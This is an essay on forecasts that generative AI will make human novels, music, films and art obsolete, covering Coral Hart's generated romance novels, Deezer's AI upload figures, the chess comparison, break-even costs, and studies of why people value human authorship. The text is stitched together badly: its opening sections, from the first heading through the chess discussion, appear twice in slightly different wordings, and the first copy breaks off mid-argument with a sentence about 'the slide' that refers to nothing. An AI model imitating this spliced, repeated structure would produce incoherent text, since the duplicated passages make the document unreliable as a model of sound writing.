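# Predictions that AI will make human creative work obsolete, and how similar forecasts have fared

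## What is being predicted, and what "obsolete" can mean

The prediction is that software will soon make novels, films, songs and pictures so well and so cheaply that human ones will be unable to compete. Investors, engineers and artists have made many versions of it since 2022, when image generators and chatbots first reached a mass public. They mean generative systems, which are trained on existing works and produce text, images, sound or video from an instruction. Only some forecasters name a year. One of the more sweeping versions is in *the future of art*, an essay on the website of the media theorist Lev Manovich. Earlier upheavals in modern art, such as the turn from figures to abstraction and the spread of museums and biennials beyond the West, gave artists more to work with, but according to the essay the next one "may make most forms of human art-making obsolete."

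Whether AI is making human creative work obsolete depends a good deal on what "obsolete" means. It also depends on what the software can do, and descriptions of that quickly become outdated.

### What the systems make, and what people still do

Coral Hart, a South African writer of mostly romance novels, began using generative AI in early 2025. She told the news agency AFP that it then produced one paragraph at a time, and each usually took two or three prompts. By October 2026 she could "draft the whole book in one sequence" and had published more than 370 books in 20 months, or about four a week (The Straits Times, *370 books in 20 months*, 2026).

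Hart decides on the concept and the style, describes the characters and outlines the chapters. Anyone who simply asks for a novel, in her words, gets "a flaming dumpster fire of trash." The system then writes a draft, which is generally not good. She runs the draft through AI again for structural edits, and once more to catch dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes have changed color. Finally, a human proofreader rewrites some passages and removes whatever still sounds like a machine.

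Keeping a long story consistent is a technical problem. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a language model keep a running record of its story, covering the characters, the events so far and what still had to happen in the plot. With this record, they went from around ten thousand words, where earlier methods had mostly stopped, to a hundred thousand, the length of a full novel, and saw no noticeable fall in consistency or writing quality.

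Model prose can be consistent and still mediocre. According to *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), it often still reads like a chat assistant's, especially at book length. Developers optimize assistants to be helpful and honest, which is not what most novels need from a narrator. The researchers propose training on whole public-domain novels. They summarize each book in layers, then teach the model to work back from the summary to the original text.

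In music, a person can contribute as little as one sentence. The company Suno released new song-making models in September 2026. According to its *Introducing v6* (2026), a user can start from a written idea, a voice memo, a picture or a video, and then ask for changes in plain language, such as adding a gospel choir to the chorus or replacing a single word of the lyrics without changing the rest.

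Film takes far more labor. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction feature by the director Zack London, opened in a Los Angeles theater on December 4, 2026, with a wide release planned for January. A generative system produced every image, but about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year on the film, with human actors for all the voices and human musicians for the score, as Inquisitr reported in *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). London compares the system to a new form of computer-generated imagery that makes it affordable to film what would otherwise cost too much. On a smaller scale, Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone, in 242 hours and 3,229 generations, as Dean described in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026). He averaged one generation every four and a half minutes, and since a short film needs a few hundred shots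 at most, he must have spent much of that time on shots he discarded.

Amazon requires authors who use its self-publishing service to disclose AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content. Under its rules, text that a tool created is AI-generated even if a person then edited it substantially. The usual terms make the same distinction. A work is *fully AI-generated* when the finished text, sound or image came out of a generative system, and *AI-assisted* when a person made the work and used such a system for part of it. Hart's novels are fully AI-generated by this definition, despite the outlines and the proofreader. London's film is harder to classify because its pictures are fully AI-generated but its voices and music are not. Reporters have still applied the phrase to the whole film, as in CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026).

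### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Suppose somebody announces in 2035 that human songwriting is obsolete. At least four different things might have happened.

Machines might have matched human quality, and there is already evidence of this in music. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music (Deezer, 2025). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a listener who cannot tell which of two songs a machine made may still like one much better.

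Audiences might also *prefer* the machine's work in a blind test, where judges aren't told who or what made each work. For example, 200 readers might each get two unsigned stories, one by a published writer and one from a generative system, and 130 of them might pick the generated one. The test should be blind because knowing that AI made a work can affect how much people enjoy it. In 2023 an anonymous creator released "Heart on My Sleeve," a song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and it drew millions of streams in days. Brian Uzzi, a professor of management, recounted in Kellogg Insight's *Will AI Kill Human Creativity?* (2023) that some listeners liked it better than most of the two singers' real songs. But many of them knew they were hearing AI and marveled at how well it did the impression, so the novelty may have been much of the appeal.

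A third possibility is that machine-made work makes up most of what people read, watch and hear. This depends little on quality, since generated background music could fill most of the world's listening hours without any listener rating it highly. On a music service, it would mean that most streams, not just most new tracks, were AI-generated. Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of everything delivered to it on peak days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Yet in April, when the share of uploads was 44%, such tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer classed most of those streams as fraudulent, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which partly explains the low figure.

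To know what audiences choose, one has to watch them as well as ask them. Economists call what people say they want their *stated preference*, and what they pick, pay for, finish or replay their *revealed preference*. The people Ipsos surveyed overwhelmingly wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, which is a stated preference. Hart answers her critics with a revealed one. "Books are selling," she says, and she estimates that she has sold more than a million. But she mentions her use of AI only where a sales platform requires it, so many of her buyers probably didn't know about it, and their purchases don't show that they chose machine writing over human writing. The purchases do suggest that those readers didn't mind the prose, and Hart herself argues that readers return rubbish books.

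Finally, people might no longer be able to earn a living from creative work. In 2025, Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK. Half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to drive down their future income, according to the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Some 39% said their income had already suffered, for instance because they had lost the other work that makes novel writing possible, which can happen even if they keep all their readers.

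Incomes can also fall in other ways while creators keep most of their audience. If readers spend $100 million a year on novels and 1,000 novelists share it, each earns an average of $100,000. If AI-generated novels then take a fifth of the money, and the number of human novelists doubles because the same tools make writing quicker, human novels still hold 80% of the market but the average novelist earns $40,000. Artists can also lose bargaining power, which is Uzzi's worry about Drake. If listeners prefer the imitation, a record company that already owns enough of a singer's recordings can train a system on them and then has much less reason to pay the singer for new ones.

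Predictions about AI and creative work are of two kinds. A *capability forecast* is a prediction that a machine will be able to make a work of a given kind or quality, such as one that matches human work or wins a blind test. A *displacement forecast* is a prediction that machine-made work will take the audience, income or jobs of human creators. "AI will write a novel good enough for a major prize" is a capability forecast, and it could come true in a year when human novelists sell more books than ever. People often confuse the two. An enthusiast may cite a prizeworthy generated novel as proof that novelists are obsolete, while a skeptic may cite busy bookshops as proof that machines can't write.

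### What chess can and cannot settle

Chess shows that the slide is a mistake. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and the gap has only widened. The program Stockfish now has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, as Jacobs notes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. On the scale chess uses, a gap that size means the weaker side should expect about one point from a hundred games. (The comparison is rough, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines.)

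Chess has kept its audience, and its best players still earn a living, decades after machines surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had 6.4 million active players in the United States on June 1, 2026, up from 4 million a year before, according to Axios' *Chess is young and hip now* (2026). Its worldwide membership has passed 250 million. Carlsen won the $250,000 first prize at the 2025 Esports World Cup, an event mentioned in *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026).

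That settles a point of logic, and I would not stretch it much further for novels.

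## What is being predicted, and what "obsolete" can mean

The prediction is that software will soon make novels, films, songs and pictures so well and so cheaply that human ones cannot compete. Investors, engineers and artists have made many versions of it since 2022, when image generators and chatbots first reached a mass public. They are referring to generative systems, which are trained on existing works and produce text, images, sound or video from an instruction. Only some forecasters name a year. One of the more sweeping versions is in *the future of art*, an essay on media theorist Lev Manovich's website. Earlier upheavals in modern art, such as the turn from figures to abstraction and the spread of museums and biennials beyond the West, gave artists more to work with. According to the essay, the next one "may make most forms of human art-making obsolete."

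Whether AI is making human creative work obsolete depends a good deal on what "obsolete" means. It also depends on what the software can do, and descriptions of that quickly become outdated.

### What the systems make, and what people still do

Coral Hart, a South African writer of mostly romance novels, began using generative AI in early 2025. She told the news agency AFP that at first she got one paragraph at a time, usually after two or three prompts. By October 2026 she could "draft the whole book in one sequence," and she had published more than 370 books in 20 months, about four a week, The Straits Times reported in *370 books in 20 months* (2026).

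Hart decides on the concept and style, describes the characters and outlines the chapters. Anyone who simply asks for a novel, she says, gets "a flaming dumpster fire of trash." The system then writes a draft, which is generally not good. She runs it through AI again for structural edits, and once more to catch dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes have changed color. Finally, a human proofreader rewrites some passages and removes whatever still sounds like a machine.

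Keeping a long story consistent is a technical problem. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a language model keep a running record of its story: the characters, the events so far, and what still had to happen in the plot. Earlier methods had mostly stopped at around ten thousand words. With the record, the model's stories grew from ten thousand words to a hundred thousand, the length of a full novel, with no noticeable fall in consistency or writing quality.

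Consistent writing can still be mediocre. According to *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), model prose often still reads like a chat assistant's, especially at book length. Developers optimize assistants to be helpful and honest, which is not what most novels need from a narrator. The researchers try to fix this by training on whole public-domain novels. They summarize each book in layers, then teach the model to work back from the summary to the original text.

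In music, the person's part can be as small as a sentence. The company Suno released new song-making models in September 2026. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), a user can start from a written idea, a voice memo, a picture or a video, and then direct changes in plain language, such as adding a gospel choir to the chorus or replacing a single word of the lyric without changing the rest.

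Feature films still take far more labor. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by the director Zack London, opened in a Los Angeles theater on December 4, 2026, ahead of a wide release in January. A generative system produced every image, but the voices and music are human, and about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year to make it, as Inquisitr reported in *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). London compares the system to a new form of computer-generated imagery that can show what would otherwise cost too much to film. Kévin Mendiboure, by contrast, made the short film *Catacombs* alone, in 242 hours and 3,229 generations, as Dean described in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026). He averaged one generation every four and a half minutes, and since a short film needs a few hundred shots at most, much of the work must have been discarding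 shots.

A work is *fully AI-generated* when a generative system produced the finished text, sound or image, and *AI-assisted* when a person made the work and used such a system for part of it. Amazon's self-publishing service uses the terms in much the same way. It requires authors to disclose AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content, and it counts text created by a tool as AI-generated even if a person then edited it substantially. Hart's novels are fully AI-generated, despite the outlines and proofreader. London's film is harder to classify because its pictures are fully AI-generated but its voices and music are not. Reporters have still applied the phrase to the whole film, as in CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026).

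### Four meanings of "obsolete"

Suppose somebody announces in 2035 that human songwriting is obsolete. At least four different things might have happened.

Machines might have matched human quality, and there is already some evidence of this in music. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, and 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music (Deezer, 2025). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a listener may be unable to tell which of two songs a machine made and still like one of them much better.

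Audiences might also *prefer* the machine's work in a blind test, where judges aren't told who or what made each work. For example, 130 of 200 readers might pick a story from a generative system over one by a published writer when both are unsigned. The test should be blind because knowing that AI made a work can affect how much people like it. "Heart on My Sleeve," a 2023 song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, drew millions of streams in days. Brian Uzzi, a professor of management, recounted in Kellogg Insight's *Will AI Kill Human Creativity?* (2023) that some listeners liked it better than most of the two singers' real songs. But many of them knew they were hearing AI and marveled at how good the impression was, so novelty may have been much of the appeal.

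Human creative work could also be called obsolete if machine work made up most of what people read, watch and hear. The machine work wouldn't have to be good. Generated background music could fill most of the world's listening hours even if no listener rated it highly. A streaming service would reach this point when most of its streams were AI-generated. Most of its new tracks could be AI-generated long before then, while hardly anyone listened to them. Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Yet in April, when such tracks were 44% of uploads, they drew only 1% to 3% of streams, and the company classed most of those streams as fraudulent, according to *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Deezer also keeps the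 tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which partly explains the low figure.

To know what audiences choose, one has to watch them as well as ask them. Economists call what people say they want their *stated preference*, and what they pick, pay for, finish or replay their *revealed preference*. The people Ipsos surveyed overwhelmingly wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, which is a stated preference. Hart answers her critics with a revealed one: "Books are selling," more than a million of them by her own estimate. Her evidence has a hole in it, though. She mentions her use of AI only where a sales platform requires it, so many of her buyers probably had no idea, and one can't read their purchases as a choice of machine writing over human writing. The most one can say is that those readers didn't mind the prose enough to stop buying. (Hart adds that readers return rubbish books.)

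Finally, people might no longer be able to earn a living from creative work. In 2025, Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published British novelists. Half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to drive down their future income, according to the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. In the same survey, 39% said their income had already suffered, for instance because they had lost the other work that makes novel writing possible, which can happen even if they keep all their readers.

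Incomes can also fall in other ways while the audience stays mostly intact. Suppose readers spend $100 million a year on novels and 1,000 novelists share it, at $100,000 each. If generated novels take a fifth of the money, and the number of human novelists doubles because the same tools make writing quicker, human novels still hold 80% of the market but the average novelist earns $40,000. Uzzi's worry about Drake involves another cause, lost bargaining power. If listeners prefer the imitation, a record company that owns enough of a singer's recordings can train a system on them, and then has much less reason to pay the singer for new ones.

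People often confuse two sorts of prediction about AI and creative work. A *capability forecast* is a prediction that a machine will be able to make a work of a given kind or quality, such as one that matches human work or wins a blind test. A *displacement forecast* is a prediction that machine-made work will take the audience, income or jobs of the people who made such work before. "AI will write a novel good enough for a major prize" is a capability forecast, and it could come true in a year when human novelists sell more books than ever. An enthusiast who confuses the two may cite a prizeworthy generated novel as proof that novelists are finished, and a skeptic may cite busy bookshops as proof that machines can't write.

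### What chess can and cannot settle

Chess is the standard example of machines overtaking people at something that people then kept doing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and the gap has only widened since. The program Stockfish now has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, as Jacobs notes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. On the scale chess uses, a gap that size means the weaker side should expect about one point from a hundred games. (The comparison is rough, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines.)

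Chess programs surpassed the best human players decades ago, but chess has kept its audience, and top players still earn money from it. Chess.com had 6.4 million active players in the United States on June 1, 2026, up from 4 million a year earlier, according to Axios' *Chess is young and hip now* (2026). It has 250 million members worldwide. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) gives Carlsen's first prize at the 2025 Esports World Cup as $250,000. Machines can therefore surpass people at an activity without taking away their audience or income.

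Chess offers little comfort beyond that. People follow a tournament to see two humans struggle, and the organizers ban engines from the games. Away from the board, where players just want the best move, they already use engines. Jacobs describes engines as sparring partners and opening laboratories that every serious player now treats as indispensable. Much creative work looks more like preparation than like a match. Someone who needs a picture of a smiling dentist for a leaflet just wants the picture and has no interest in the illustrator's struggle. A reader who has followed one novelist for twenty years may be closer to the chess fan. The comparison with chess doesn't show where most readers, viewers and listeners fall between those two.

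### Four positions on the prediction

Some people accept the prediction almost entirely. In *The AI Takeover of All Media Is Coming*, Charles Ferguson (2026), a documentary maker who has spent three years investing in AI, expects the technology to take over "everything from advertising and novels to movies and journalism" (as reprinted in Nepal News, 2026).

Others think audiences will keep choosing human work because they want contact with another person. *Book publishers must fight back against AI* (The Spectator, 2026) argues that "a writer is a person and a person is a mess," and that readers identify with that mess because they are messes too.

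A less dramatic prediction is that human work will survive but pay less. Collett's figures suggest that many novelists expect this. Since 85% expect lower incomes and only half expect replacement, at least a third expect lower incomes but not replacement. A person can believe this and also believe that readers prefer human authors.

The remaining position dismisses such forecasts. People have announced the death of the novel for a century or so, yet it is "still very much with us," in the words of The New European's *ai is doing wrong by writers*. The often-told story of Victorian experts who expected horse manure to bury their cities makes the same point. Stated carefully, this is an argument from a *base rate*, the share of past forecasts of a given kind that came true, used as a starting estimate for a new one. If two of twenty earlier forecasts that a machine would finish off an art had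 come true, one would start the new forecast at about 10% and adjust from there. The hard part is deciding which forecasts to count. The novel has outlived the arrival of film, radio and television, but the trade of copying books by hand did not long outlive the printing press, and it is a matter of judgment whether that case belongs in the same group.

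## The case that machine-made work will replace human work

Few people set out this argument step by step, but those who expect machines to take over most creative work tend to rely on the same four premises:

1. Generated work will get good enough that most audiences notice nothing wrong with it.
2. A work will cost almost nothing to make, and anyone will be able to order one to their own taste.
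3. People choose what they enjoy, and care little about who made it.
4. Platforms will carry whatever holds people's attention.

Suppose all four are true of novels. A reader opens a bookselling app and finds thousands of machine-written books of exactly the kind she likes, for a dollar or less each and as enjoyable as anything a person has written. She has no reason except habit to buy books written by people, and human novelists eventually stop writing or do it unpaid.

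### Quality, and the founders' two years

Ferguson, whose documentary *Inside Job* won an Oscar, published his essay on the AI takeover of media at Project Syndicate on January 16, 2026. In the months before, he had asked founders and senior executives at the AI filmmaking startups Runway, Arcana, Flick, Koyal and Zingroll how long it would be until someone without technical skills could make a complete feature film that matches an ordinary Hollywood release in its characters and polish. Their answers ranged from one to three years and averaged about two, according to the Nepal News reprint of the essay. Two years from publication would be early 2028. Ferguson thinks the technology can already do this for simple short films and commercials.

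The people he asked sell the tools in question, and they need customers and investors to believe that the date is near. Ferguson discloses at the end of the essay that he has money in the outcome too, as a limited partner in six AI venture funds and a shareholder in Nvidia, Microsoft and several AI startups. He doesn't name any of the five film companies among his holdings, though his funds may own some of them. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* reached a theater eleven months after the essay came out, but it took 31 people a year to make and used human voices, so it is some way from a film that one untrained person could make.

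The founders' estimate concerns what AI will be able to do. Elon Musk has also predicted that machine-made films will arrive soon. Ferguson goes further and predicts that AI will replace people, writing that "within a decade, human actors will become historical artifacts," along with cinematographers, stunt performers and costume designers. The founders' estimate alone doesn't support that prediction, because audiences may still want to see human actors even if someone can make a good film without them.

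The quality premise requires only work that most of the audience will accept, and that bar may be lower in some kinds of writing than in others. There is evidence that AI systems already meet it in short passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a blind test in which readers preferred excerpts from a model trained on one author's books to imitations by writers from top graduate programs. The excerpts were at most 450 words long, though, and a reader who likes one page may still give up on a 100,000-word novel.

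### Cost, with a break-even example

Film shows the largest savings in dollars. Wonder, a studio that makes videos with AI, told the Taipei Times (2026) that it can cut the cost of a finished minute to between $10,000 and $20,000, while high-end film and television might cost $500,000 to $1 million a minute. For a 90-minute feature, that would be a fall from at least $45 million to at most $1.8 million. These are the company's own figures. Wonder still pays filmmakers. It invests a lump sum in a filmmaker, for instance $25,000, and takes half the rights.

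AI makes text so cheap that a company can discard most of what it generates. HOLYWATER, a Ukrainian startup that Ferguson describes, writes huge numbers of stories with AI and uses their popularity to guide which short films it makes for phones. The audience as a whole thus influences what gets made, without knowing it. Ferguson puts HOLYWATER's revenue at more than $100 million a year and says it is more than doubling annually. He looks forward to a more personal version of AI filmmaking, in which he gives a screenplay to an AI "studio," gets back a rough cut, and revises it until every line and camera angle is right, without having to beg financiers for money.

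The cheaper a book is to produce, the fewer copies it must sell to break even. The trained writers in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues would earn about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. Producing the same amount of raw text in a given author's style cost a median of $81, nearly all of it for fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on that author's complete works. If, for illustration, the publisher earns $2 per copy, the human manuscript needs 12,500 buyers to cover these costs and the generated one needs 41.

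Earning $2 a copy is realistic. The romance novelist Coral Hart reported earning six figures from about 50,000 sales of more than 200 generated novels, according to Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself*. That is $2 or more a copy and fewer than 250 copies a title. A book that earns $500 would not repay a $25,000 manuscript, but it would make a profit if the manuscript cost $81, and someone who can produce 200 such books a year has a business. Hart later estimated that she had sold more than a million copies, or about 2,700 for each of her 370 books, which is still far short of the 12,500 needed to repay $25,000 at $2 a copy.

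The $81 covers only computing. The model in the study wrote separate excerpts, so somebody would have to steer it through a plot, join the pieces into a coherent book and edit the result. The figure also excludes any payment to the author whose books the model learned from. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that US courts should not treat this sort of training as fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission, and a license from a well-known novelist could easily cost more than everything else put together.

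Readers also have to find the book. Suppose editing, a cover and advertising cost $3,000 for either a human or a generated novel. The human novel then has to sell 14,000 copies to cover its costs and the generated one 1,541, so the generated book's advantage shrinks from about three hundred to one to about nine to one. It could shrink further, because cheap books bring in more sellers competing for the same readers, and those sellers will bid up the price of advertising.

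### Whether people care who made it

Much of the evidence that audiences don't care whether a work is machine-made comes from people who sell AI-generated books. Elizabeth Ann West co-founded Future Fiction Press, which publishes only AI-generated novels. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," she told The New York Times, as quoted in The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. Hart asked the newspaper who would win a race between a writer who needs six months for a book and one who needs a day.

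Both of them also sell courses on how to write romance with AI, as Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* points out, so they profit when other people believe that such books are the future. That is a reason for caution about their figures, though it doesn't make the figures false. The bigger difficulty is the first half of West's sentence. Sales to readers who weren't told, like many of Hart's, can't show that people would go on buying once they knew. If all readers were truly indifferent, nobody would need to hide anything. (West's own press does put a disclaimer on its Amazon pages, so its sales would be more informative than Hart's, provided that buyers read the disclaimer.)

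Hart's race argument has a similar gap. Readers don't reward speed itself, so someone who publishes 200 books a year beats someone who publishes two only if readers are willing to swap one writer's books for the other's. The argument assumes they are, which is what it was supposed to prove.

### What platforms will carry

Proponents can point to what executives say they are doing. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told investors that the company would add "yet another huge corpus of content" made or remixed with AI to its recommendation system, according to Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*. By July 2026 he was describing AI content as a third major source of content for Instagram, alongside friends and creators, according to Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Will Create An 'Infinite' Instagram* (2026). Meta stands to gain both from this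 content and from the tools it builds to make it.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, is more guarded. In *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes him as saying that the app doesn't reduce the reach of AI content "just for being AI content" and that its ranking aims to show people what they like. He also says there is a lot of slop, that users should know when AI generated something, and that Instagram wants to stop people from using AI to copy creators' work. He considers an outright ban impractical.

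Deezer, by contrast, keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so a platform can exclude much generated work if it wants to. The platform premise is therefore a claim about what companies will find profitable, which could change if users complain or leave. If Instagram shows people what they like, as Mosseri's account of ranking suggests, its feeds will fill with generated work only to the extent that people like it, and the premise depends mostly on the audience.

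### What novelists expect

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* reports that 51% of the novelists in Clementine Collett's survey hold that view, though they have every reason to hope it is wrong. The survey ran from February to May 2025, and 90% of the novelists publish through traditional houses. Collett also surveyed 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing, and all of them took part anonymously. Two-thirds of all respondents called romance authors "extremely threatened," and about six in ten said the same of thriller and crime writers.

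The 51% is about 132 of the 258 novelists in the sample. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of six points either way, so "half" is as precise as the figure allows. The result has no date, so a novelist who expects replacement by 2030 counts the same as one who expects it by 2070. The survey also measures fear among writers, and is only indirect evidence about readers. Novelists know their own trade, and unlike West they don't profit if people believe them, or not in the same way. But they have a political interest in alarm, since 86% of all respondents wanted AI companies to ask permission and pay before using their work, and a government that expects novelists to vanish is more likely to agree.

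The novelist Tracy Chevalier, responding to the findings, worries that profit-driven publishers will almost inevitably choose books with no advances or royalties to pay, and that readers will buy them because they cost less, as people buy machine-made jumpers although hand-knitted ones exist. This could happen even if readers aren't indifferent to whether a person wrote the book, since plenty of people who buy machine-made jumpers would prefer hand-knitted ones but won't pay the difference.

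### Which premise the conclusion cannot do without

Chevalier's jumper suggests a way to put the four premises together. Imagine a reader choosing between a human novel and a generated one, and express everything in dollars. She buys the human novel if

*the value to her of human authorship > the enjoyment gap + the price gap,*

where the enjoyment gap is how much more she would enjoy the generated book if she didn't know who wrote it, and the price gap is how much less it costs. Say that the human novel costs $6, the generated one costs $1, and she would enjoy them equally. The gaps add up to $5. If a human author is worth $3 to her, she buys the generated book, and if a human author is worth $8, she doesn't. The audience premise in its strict form sets that value at zero. The argument can manage with less, since it needs only a value smaller than the two gaps for most people, most of the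 time.

The cost premise is about machines and widens the price gap, while the quality premise is partly about machines and partly about what audiences notice, and widens the enjoyment gap. Each can make up for some weakness in the other, since readers may choose a dull story if it's free or pay full price for a brilliant one. The platform premise is the easiest to drop, because a reader whose favorite store refuses generated books can ask a chatbot for a story directly. The argument needs the audience premise, because if most readers value human authorship highly enough, the conclusion fails for them, however good the machines get and however many platforms carry machine-made work. Yet the argument's supporters offer less evidence for this premise than for any of the others.

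Low costs help the argument less than the break-even figures suggest. A producer's costs may fall three-hundredfold, but nobody can undercut a $6 novel by more than $6, and a reader about to spend eight hours with a book may not care much about saving $5. Listeners on a subscription music service save nothing, because they pay the same whatever they play. But the argument already looks strong for commissioned work such as leaflet illustrations, where the buyer may save hundreds of dollars and usually doesn't care who drew the picture.

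In *the future of art*, Lev Manovich argues that the special status of art is recent. The idea of the artist as an elevated figure took shape in the Romantic period, barely two centuries ago, and he expects it to be fragile. If he is right, later generations may care much less than people do now about whether a human made a novel or a picture.

Manovich argues that enjoyment won't necessarily keep people making art, because societies have given up pleasant and psychologically valuable practices before. His main examples are ritual and religion. He also doubts that art-making is as widespread as people assume, saying that few adults draw, sing or play an instrument, and that the only truly popular artistic activity is phone photography, which is largely automated. He makes images with generative AI himself, and some of them illustrate *the future of art* on the Streaming Museum's website.

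The comparison with religion shows that such a decline is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is, and Manovich claims only that it is possible. He rules out the disappearance of art in the next five or ten years and calls it "quite conceivable" in fifty or seventy. He grants that neither photography nor the web killed art, and he expects storytelling, singing and decoration to persist in some form. The essay opens with the possibility that most human art-making will become obsolete, but by the end he expects it mainly to lose prestige.

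## The case that audiences will keep wanting human work

There are several arguments that audiences will keep valuing human authorship. Some people think audiences value a work partly for its origin, and others think art is communication, which needs a person who means something by it. People also like to enjoy the same things as other people, and they tend to spend more on whatever machines can't make plentiful. An objection can defeat one of these arguments without defeating the others, and each gives a reason to doubt a different kind of obsolescence.

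### Where a work comes from

The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments with imaginary cases for *Art and authenticity* (2012) to find out why people value a perfect copy of a painting so much less than the original. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and half read that one artist had copied the other's picture. The first group gave the two paintings similar values, while the second valued the copy especially low and the earlier painting especially high, according to *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012). Both groups judged the same two pictures, so only the story behind them can explain the difference.

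Newman and Bloom call this effect *performance*, meaning that people value a work partly as a creative achievement, and a copyist has achieved less. Their second explanation is *contagion*, the belief that an artist's touch leaves something of the artist in the object. They had 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. People valued the bronze much more if it was made by hand instead of with machinery, but this mattered far less for the furniture. Newman also reports in *The duality of art* (2013) that people valued a reproduction by the artist well above an authorized one by the artist's assistant. A generated picture does badly on both counts, since no artist touched it and whoever typed the instruction achieved little. But the participants were estimating prices for imaginary objects, so these results show only stated preferences.

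Contagion probably does little to make people prefer human-made novels and music. Marsh and Hick (2014), in *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art*, asked 32 people whether famous works would still exist if someone destroyed the originals. On average, 58% said yes for the *Mona Lisa* and Michelangelo's *David*, compared with 99% for a group of books, poems and songs that included *A Tale of Two Cities* and "Hey Jude." Dickens touched his manuscript just as Leonardo touched his panel, so if touch were what mattered, people should have answered similarly for both. Performance may still apply to a novel, because a reader can admire the person who wrote it, but experiments on paintings and bronzes can't show that.

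Fakes are a problem for this argument, because buyers pay for the origin they believe in. *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer in 1937, and critics admired it until it turned out to be a forgery by Han van Meegeren, when its value collapsed. An AI-generated novel sold under a human name could likewise earn the full premium for human authorship until someone found out. Forgery is profitable only because people care who made things, but an honest writer still needs a way to prove authorship. In March 2026 the Society of Authors, a British writers' body, launched a "Human Authored" logo (Dancey-Downs, 2026, *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*). Authors make the declaration themselves, so the logo depends on their honesty, and accusations of secret AI use have been hard to settle.

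Tastes could also change. Adler (2023) argues in the *NYU Law Review* that the art market's rule of valuing only the authentic object is "protean, often arbitrary," and ultimately a fiction that everyone has agreed on. People born after 2022 might agree on a different one. The best reply is a study, cited by Newman, in which three- and four-year-olds asked to name a drawing relied more on what the artist had meant to draw than on what the drawing looked like. Children that young are unlikely to have learned this from the art market, which suggests that interest in makers comes from something more basic than the market's conventions. It doesn't suggest that adults will pay more for human work. In an experiment by Abel and Johnson, reported in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, people rated a story lower when told that AI wrote it but were willing to pay just as much to finish reading it.

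People's preference for human-made work has no effect when they don't know who made what, so it can't stop machines from matching human quality or winning blind tests. It does partly protect incomes, mostly those of people who sell one-off objects. It could also keep machine work from making up most of what people read and hear, but only if they know what they are choosing and care enough to act on it.

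### Choices, and somebody who means them

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a well-known case against machine art in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024). Art, he writes, "is something that results from making a lot of choices." A writer makes roughly one choice per word, so a 10,000-word story contains about 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the system has to fill in the rest. It can average other writers' choices, which produces bland text, or imitate one writer, which produces derivative text. Chiang thinks this applies to entertainment too. He doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another of the same meaning.

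The essay makes two arguments. The first, about choices, concerns how good the work will be. The second, about communication, is that words count as language only if somebody intends to communicate with them. A child's fan letter to an athlete matters because she means it, even if a hundred other children have written nearly the same letter. Better software could refute the first argument without affecting the second.

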